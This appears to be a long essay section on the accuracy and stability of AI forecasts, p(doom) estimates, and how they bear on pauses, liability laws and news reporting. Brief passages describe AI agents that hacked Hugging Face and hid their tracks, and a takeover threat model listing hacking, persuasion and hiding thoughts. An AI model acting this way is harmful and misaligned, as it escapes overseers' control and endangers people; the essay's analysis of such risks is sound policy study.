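This group did well on most of the benchmarks. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and they overestimated public concern by even more. Their largest underestimate was of revenue. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would probably have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

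The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would not invent truly new threats, but they had not expected models to give so much help to people with only basic training. Forecasters did better on two other ratings that also rose, giving a 60 percent chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65 percent for models' ability to act without human help.

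People who expect very fast progress also make mistakes. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The same group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, still came 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey. One of his worst answers was on RE-Bench, where he had expected faster progress.

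### Results from 2026

So far, most errors in forecasts about 2026 have been underestimates. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its monthly panel, about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

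The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved a combined three. The panel's forecast for 2026 was equivalent to a single model solving about two.

A few months later the panel made a similar error on a different measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of an expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what this figure would be by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

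Cotra also underestimated progress, though not by as much. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave 20 percent. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematics olympiad and could play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

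Her probabilities may still be well calibrated. They implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August she counted two of the easier tasks as done and a third as probably done. She also thought AI had completed one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper, "in spirit".

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least 50 percent by 2030.

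In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified every step by the next day.

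In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before one was announced, they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

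AI forecasters can make the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its benchmark. Yet when someone asked Claude how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent and described any estimate above 0.5 percent as badly miscalibrated.

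The panel's error may not show up in formal scores for a while. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after a solution is published before accepting it. No proof from 2026 can count before late 2028, so a low forecast for 2027 will score well whatever the reason for it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who had read the rules, gave only 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Someone who gave 2 percent for 2027 because they thought AI couldn't do mathematics would get the same score on that question.

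### From capabilities to control

Many of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Whether they also underestimated the risk of losing control depends on how the speed of AI progress is related to human control.

LEAP panellists think faster progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. If, after seeing the results of 2026, she raised the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent, her estimate of the risk would rise to 6.8 percent.

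The same evidence might not affect the running example, because that figure already assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Learning that superintelligence will come sooner changes the figure only if the date affects how well people can control it.

An earlier date would leave people less time to solve alignment and write laws. The 2025 survey also suggests that forecasters overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue. If public concern leads governments to act and revenue encourages companies to race, both errors would have made forecasters too hopeful about control.

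But faster progress could also help. AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might be able to do useful alignment research, and alarming incidents might come early enough for people to respond. LEAP panellists disagreed about this, but some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. A computer can check every line of a proof, but no comparable test shows that a superintelligence will accept correction. If AI gets much better at improving AI and only slightly better at alignment, humans are less likely to keep control. If researchers can turn parts of alignment into problems that a computer can check, the same methods would help with alignment too.

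Cotra did not automatically raise her estimates for extreme outcomes when AI reached her milestones earlier than she had predicted. One reason was that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Even so, she thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could happen in 2026.

A poor record of predicting capabilities is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecaster's dates, and a reason to ask whether their estimate of control depends on slow progress. If a forecaster gives humans a 90 percent chance of keeping control because she expects 30 years of gradual improvement, the results of 2026 are evidence against her estimate, but they have little bearing on the same estimate from someone who thinks alignment is easy.

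### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

If the most accurate short-range forecasters all gave high estimates of AI risk, or all gave low ones, that would be some reason to believe them. To look for such a pattern, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the persuasion tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

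This makes it harder to dismiss either side as bad at forecasting. But the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Even if it included all 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to tell from chance. The tournament also had only 38 resolved questions, and it takes about 100 to tell skill from luck. When luck accounts for much of people's scores, any link between skill and beliefs about risk will look weaker than it is.

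The most and least accurate groups in the tournament also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in accuracy to compare with beliefs about risk. Many of the questions were about energy, nuclear weapons or bioweapons, and people could do well on them by predicting that little would change, which may not help in judging a technology nobody has built yet.

On the AI questions alone, the more worried forecasters seem to have been more accurate. On average, experts gave the four results in the first table a 24.6 percent chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent, and AI experts had also given much higher estimates of extinction risk. This comparison is weak evidence, because the groups differed in many other ways and the four results mostly reflect one error about the speed of progress. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030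 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If he does, it would surprise the superforecasters more than the olympiad result did, and the experts about as much. But it would only test forecasts about capabilities, and someone who predicted it could still be badly wrong about what happens afterwards.

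### How much the numbers move

Researchers can test whether an estimate is stable without waiting to see what happens. If people give very different answers to the same question when nothing relevant has changed, at least some of those answers must be wrong.

The AI Impacts surveys show that forecasts of dates can be unstable. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. It had moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

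ChatGPT was released in the year before the 2023 survey, so researchers had reason to change their minds. But Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 specific tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven of them moving later. Researchers seem to have become much more impressed with AI in general without much changing their predictions of when it would do specific tasks.

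The forecast for the automation of every occupation moved even more, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and then 2116 in 2023. In all three surveys it was more than 60 years later than the forecast for the automation of every task, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the one about all occupations.

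An estimate of control with a deadline depends heavily on which of these dates it uses. Suppose a forecaster sees a 65 percent chance of losing control once machines can do everything humans can. The forecast for tasks gives a 50 percent chance that machines get there by 2047, so her overall chance of losing control to them is 32.5 percent. The forecast for occupations reaches 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116, so the chance by 2047 might be about 15 percent. Her overall figure would then be about 10 percent, although her 65 percent estimate hasn't changed.

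AI Impacts surveyed mostly different people each time, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

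This is fairly stable, but one point is a large step on that scale, since it separates electricity from agriculture. So many people moving sharply down is also odd, because AI did better in that period than most forecasters had expected. Some may have had good reasons, but some of the movement is probably noise. The institute asked about AI's importance, and answers about control could be less stable, because people understand "control" in different ways.

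A changing estimate can also be a good sign. After the Riemann proof, a betting market implied a better than 50 percent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028. A week earlier it had implied 5 percent. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but also thought 5 percent had been too low. A forecaster who changed none of her numbers that week would have been ignoring strong evidence.

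An estimate can also be tested by asking how the forecaster expects it to change. Her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, so if she expects next year's evidence to raise it on average, she should raise it now. Suppose she puts the chance that humans lose control at 20 percent, and sees a 10 percent chance that an alarming incident next year will raise her estimate to 65 percent. Without an incident, her estimate should fall to 15 percent, because 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 15 = 20. If she expects to stay at 20 percent in a quiet year, her estimate today is too low.

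Anyone who regularly publishes estimates of control could use this test without waiting to see whether humans lose control. But it needs a long record. The forecaster in the example should expect several small falls in a row, and even if rises and falls were equally likely, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Most researchers have published only one or two estimates of the same outcome.

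Some experts have described how much their own estimates vary. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah once gave a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by pursuing goals in conflict with ours, even without additional work by people concerned about the long-term future. He later wrote that he wouldn't take the number too seriously. He might have said 80 or 95 percent at another time of day or if the question had been worded slightly differently, though he doubted that he would have said 70 or 99. Answers between 80 and 95 percent imply a risk of between 5 and 20 percent, a fourfold difference.

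Shah also warned against comparing people by their numbers. His estimate was far from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but after talking they found they agreed about most things except how to combine the considerations into a probability. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who had also said 90 percent. When someone asked him about bad outcomes other than extinction, he mostly declined to answer. He could imagine saying more than 90 percent or about zero, depending on how one defined people's "actual" values.

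Shah's range gives an idea of how precise the running example could be. The odds are 9 to 1 at 90 percent, 4 to 1 at 80 percent and 19 to 1 at 95 percent, so his odds could change by a little more than a factor of two in either direction from one occasion to another. If the odds of a forecaster who said 32.5 percent varied as much, she might have said anything from 18 to 50 percent on another day. She could check how much her estimate varies by answering again after a few weeks, without looking at her first answer.

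## Using the estimates in decisions and reporting them

An estimate gives a government little basis for a law if the forecaster who says 32.5 percent today might have said 18 or 50 percent on another day. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such figures at all. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately. But they think a government owes people a justification for limiting what they may do, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't provide one.

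### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence before taking AI forecasts seriously, just as people would if someone announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years.

Past cases are one kind of evidence for a probability estimate. A car insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor say these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone can build or control a superintelligence.

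A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is purely physical, whereas the risk from AI depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

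Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while at least a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12 percent or less. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

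Track records can't show whose judgement to trust, partly because overestimating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better Brier score. Someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

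They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to AI safety. They add that the logarithmic score, another scoring rule, penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. This last reason is weaker because, as they explain in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, which is the right figure for a decision based on expected harm.

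Errors in small probabilities matter when billions of lives are at stake. Even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but if the true risk is one in a million, a government acting on the 1 percent estimate is overestimating the risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

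The argument about track records is strong for very small probabilities but doesn't apply to the running example. Ten forecasts would be enough to expose someone who says 65 percent about events that happen 5 percent of the time. The lack of similar events to test people on is a problem in both cases.

### What a refusal leaves undecided

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object that P(doom) estimates have too little support. The host of the podcast Doom Debates missed this point in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which people give probabilities to uncertain beliefs and revise them as evidence arrives.

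A product manager at Metaculus gives a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that stating probabilities makes people accountable because others can see who predicts AI progress well. This accountability helps with forecasts of AI progress, but much less with forecasts of control.

After Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent, Gold (2026) asked AI company employees, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, to warn people without using numbers. Gold, an engineer, says the public hears "10 percent" as an expert's measurement. That is probably true, but words can be interpreted in even more ways. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the term only for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower. They could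 tell how much their view differed from Khan's only because she gave a number.

The main reply is that a government has to decide something anyway. Suppose it is considering a one-year delay in the development of superintelligence. It values the harm from losing control at 100 units, the delay would cost 1 unit, and the delay would cut the risk by a tenth, for example from 50 to 45 percent. If p is the risk without a delay, the expected loss that the delay prevents is

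100 × p × 0.1 = 10p

At a 5 percent risk, the delay saves 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit it loses. The savings equal the loss at 10 percent and reach 6.5 units at 65 percent. A government that accepts these values and still rejects the delay because nobody knows the risk is acting as though the risk is below 10 percent.

This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. Their objection is partly about legitimacy, and a government might think it has no right to impose a delay on people who reasonably disagree about the danger. But their own advice depends on judgements about risk. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader commented under the essay that anyone so uncertain about the forecasts should be uncertain about that too. The reader also asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high, not only if it is negligible.

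### When disagreement among experts matters

Disagreement among experts affects the decision only when some estimates are above the break-even point and others are below it. Five experts who put the risk at 15, 25, 40, 60 and 90 percent should all favour the delay. If they instead put it at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 3 and 8 percent, they should all reject the delay, even though the highest estimate is 800 times the lowest.

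This happens with the panel that gave 1, 5, 20, 50 and 95 percent. Two experts should oppose the delay and three should support it. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds are all above the break-even point of 10 percent, so all three favour the delay. If the delay cost 3 units, the break-even point would be 30 percent. Only the mean would favour the delay then, so the government would have to decide how to combine the answers.

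The probability also has to match the harm and the period being considered. The running example's 65 to 70 percent assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. If there is only a 10 percent chance of that in the period the government cares about, the overall risk is 6.5 to 7 percent, and the delay isn't worthwhile. A published probability of extinction can't replace the probability of losing control either, because the example's 100 units measure the average harm from a loss of control, which many people might survive.

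Some actions cost so little that the size of the risk hardly affects whether they are worth taking. Gowers agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He reasons that if mathematicians reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million. If he means a tenth of a percentage point, that number is the same whether the initial risk was 5 or 50 percent. If he means reducing a 5 percent risk by a thousandth of its value, the expected number is about 400,000, which would still justify a small institute.

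But the 0.1 percent is a guess too. With billions of lives at stake, the backers of almost any project could justify it by claiming a tiny reduction in risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this way of thinking to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

### How much a delay would help

The break-even point depends as much on the effect of the delay as on its cost:

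| Effect of the delay on the risk | Units saved at a 5% risk | Units saved at a 65% risk | Break-even risk if the delay costs 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a fifth | 1 | 13 | 5% |
| Cuts it by a tenth | 0.5 | 6.5 | 10% |
| Cuts it by a twentieth | 0.25 | 3.25 | 20% |
| Cuts it by a fiftieth | 0.1 | 1.3 | 50% |
| Cuts it by a hundredth | 0.05 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Raises it by a twentieth | −0.25 | −3.25 | None |

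Two people who agree that the risk is 65 percent should still disagree about a delay if one thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth and the other thinks it would cut it by a hundredth. In an online discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson said that an international pause could plausibly do ten times as much good if it came when AI was able to help solve the problems. He would choose a pause in two years over one now, but he worried that quibbling over the timing could make any pause less likely.

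A delay could also do nothing or make things worse. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, even the supporter of a pause admits that China might refuse to join, or might agree and then secretly cheat. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that enforcing a global pause would require institutions powerful enough to create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny.

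A government can average over these possibilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the delay cuts the risk by a fifth, a 30 percent chance that it does nothing, and a 20 percent chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. On average, the delay then cuts the risk by 8 percent (0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 10), which puts the break-even point at 12.5 percent.

Multiplying the average risk by the average reduction from a delay can mislead if the delay helps least when the danger is greatest. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, a year's delay lowers the risk from 90 percent to 88.2 percent, a relative reduction of 2 percent. If it is easy, the delay lowers the risk from 10 percent to 8.2 percent, a relative reduction of 18 percent. Multiplying the average risk of 50 percent by the average relative reduction of 10 percent gives a saving of 5 percentage points. The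 true expected saving is only 1.8 points, because the delay lowers the risk by that amount in both cases.

Experts rarely give the figures needed for this calculation. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker has to know what an intervention would change, which p(doom) doesn't show. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI, because nobody can define what "no safety work" would mean when companies want controllable products anyway. A more practical approach is to ask each expert for two probabilities, one if development continues as they expect and one if governments impose a particular delay. Both would still be guesses, but the difference between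 them would estimate how much the delay changes the risk.

### Acting before the disputes are settled

Irving doesn't think governments can wait for better estimates, and he wants a pause in AI development now. He gave his estimate of about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies to show that the most fundamental debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, he thinks a superintelligent AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He says companies already train AI for very similar abilities.

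His conclusion doesn't depend on the 50 percent being accurate. A delay that cuts the risk by a tenth and costs 1 unit would be worthwhile even if the true risk were a quarter of his estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent would need the delay to cut the risk by a third before agreeing with him.

A company that pauses alone may achieve nothing if its rivals carry on. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which the company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that its rivals follow, in which case the company loses 1 unit and the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. If they don't follow, the company resumes after losing 0.2 units and the risk is unchanged. The expected loss is 0.4 units and the expected cut is 2.5 percent of the risk, so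 the pause breaks even at a risk of 16 percent. If the company stayed paused whatever its rivals did, the break-even risk would be 40 percent.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, propose a different response. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. They now want governments to make companies liable for what their agents do, set standards for how companies govern themselves, and pay for defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. They would spend additional money on controlling agents rather than alignment.

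These measures could be worthwhile at almost any estimate of the risk. Suppose a liability law costs 0.1 units and cuts the risk of losing control by a fiftieth. If that were its only benefit, the law would break even at a 5 percent risk. If it also prevents 0.1 units of damage from ordinary hacking, its benefits cover its cost even if superintelligence never arrives. But a government that adopts the law would still have to decide about the delay, because at a 65 percent risk the law would leave a risk of almost 64 percent.

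The two sides disagree most about whether clear warnings will come in time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from causing serious harm, hid their tracks badly, and provoked a fierce public reaction. If later failures are equally visible, governments can respond to each one. But if Irving is right about a phase shift above human level, today's clumsy agents are a poor guide to a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. Both mistakes made the situation look safer than it was, which is a reason to doubt that their gradual approach will keep up.

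A more radical objection is that a pause might never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment drives much of AI's progress, so a pause would probably scare off investors and be hard to reverse. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. If a permanent stop would mean a loss of 50 units and a delay has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, the delay's expected loss rises from 1 unit to 3.5, and the break-even risk rises from 10 to 35 percent. That would change the decision for someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, but not for the forecaster in the running example.

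In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a permanent stop is unlikely. She compares worrying about one to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If she is right and the chance is only 1 percent, the break-even point is 15 percent.

### The comparison with dams and reactors

Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Globaia puts the risk that people tolerate from one existing dam at 1 in 10,000 a year. The running example's chance of losing control, converted to a constant yearly rate over 75 years, is about 1.5 percent a year, or roughly 150 times as high. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the level tolerated for a dam.

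That result shows one problem with the comparison. A dam that would kill 1,000 people if it failed causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year at the tolerated failure rate. An event that kills everyone would need a risk of about 1 in 80 billion a year to keep the average that low. No one could show that a superintelligence met this limit, or even the limit for a dam, because there are no past failures to count.

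Refusing permission also has different effects. Rejecting an unsafe dam leaves the valley as it was, but if one country stops its companies from building superintelligence, a less careful developer elsewhere might build it instead. The number of projects matters too, because a limit for one dam is a poor guide to the total risk from thousands of them, whereas a single superintelligence could be enough to end human control everywhere.

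The comparison with dams is more useful for deciding who has the burden of proof. A dam's builders normally have to show that it is safe before they fill the reservoir. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. When evidence is lacking, their rule favours development and the rule for dams favours caution, even if everyone agrees on the probability.

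### Reporting an estimate

A useful report of an estimate specifies the outcome, the period covered and any conditions, such as whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. It gives the forecaster's name and the date of the estimate. For a survey, it includes how the organisers chose participants, how many replied and how widely their answers varied. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters should explain their process and evidence. They also advise policymakers to ignore surveys that present only a combined number.

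Many news reports in September 2026 left out some of this. Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade but given no probability, and Hubinger's figure was for the next ten years. Chen's headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), combines the two statements, though the article's summary attributes the figure to Hubinger. The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), combines the same number and date.

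The change of date makes a large difference. If Hubinger's total risk were exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent. It would be lower if most of the danger came later, with superintelligence.

Smaller changes can also mislead. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post in full, but its headline drops "more than" and its opening adds a condition that isn't in the post, "without proper safeguards". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* does better, because its full headline keeps "more than" and the ten-year timeframe, and attributes the figure to an Anthropic safety researcher.

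| | Chen's headline | Hubinger's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | More than 10%, with no upper figure |
| Outcome | AI "kills us" | AI kills all humans |
| Period | By 2030 | Within ten years, so by September 2036 |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Who gave it | Jacob Coxon | Evan Hubinger, speaking for himself |

A more accurate headline would be "Anthropic safety researcher sees more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years". The first paragraph could supply what doesn't fit:

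Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the figure in a post on X in September 2026. It is his personal judgement, and he did not explain in the post how he reached it. He considers the risk from current models low but worries about future systems that improve themselves. Other estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among 29 AI experts and 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters.
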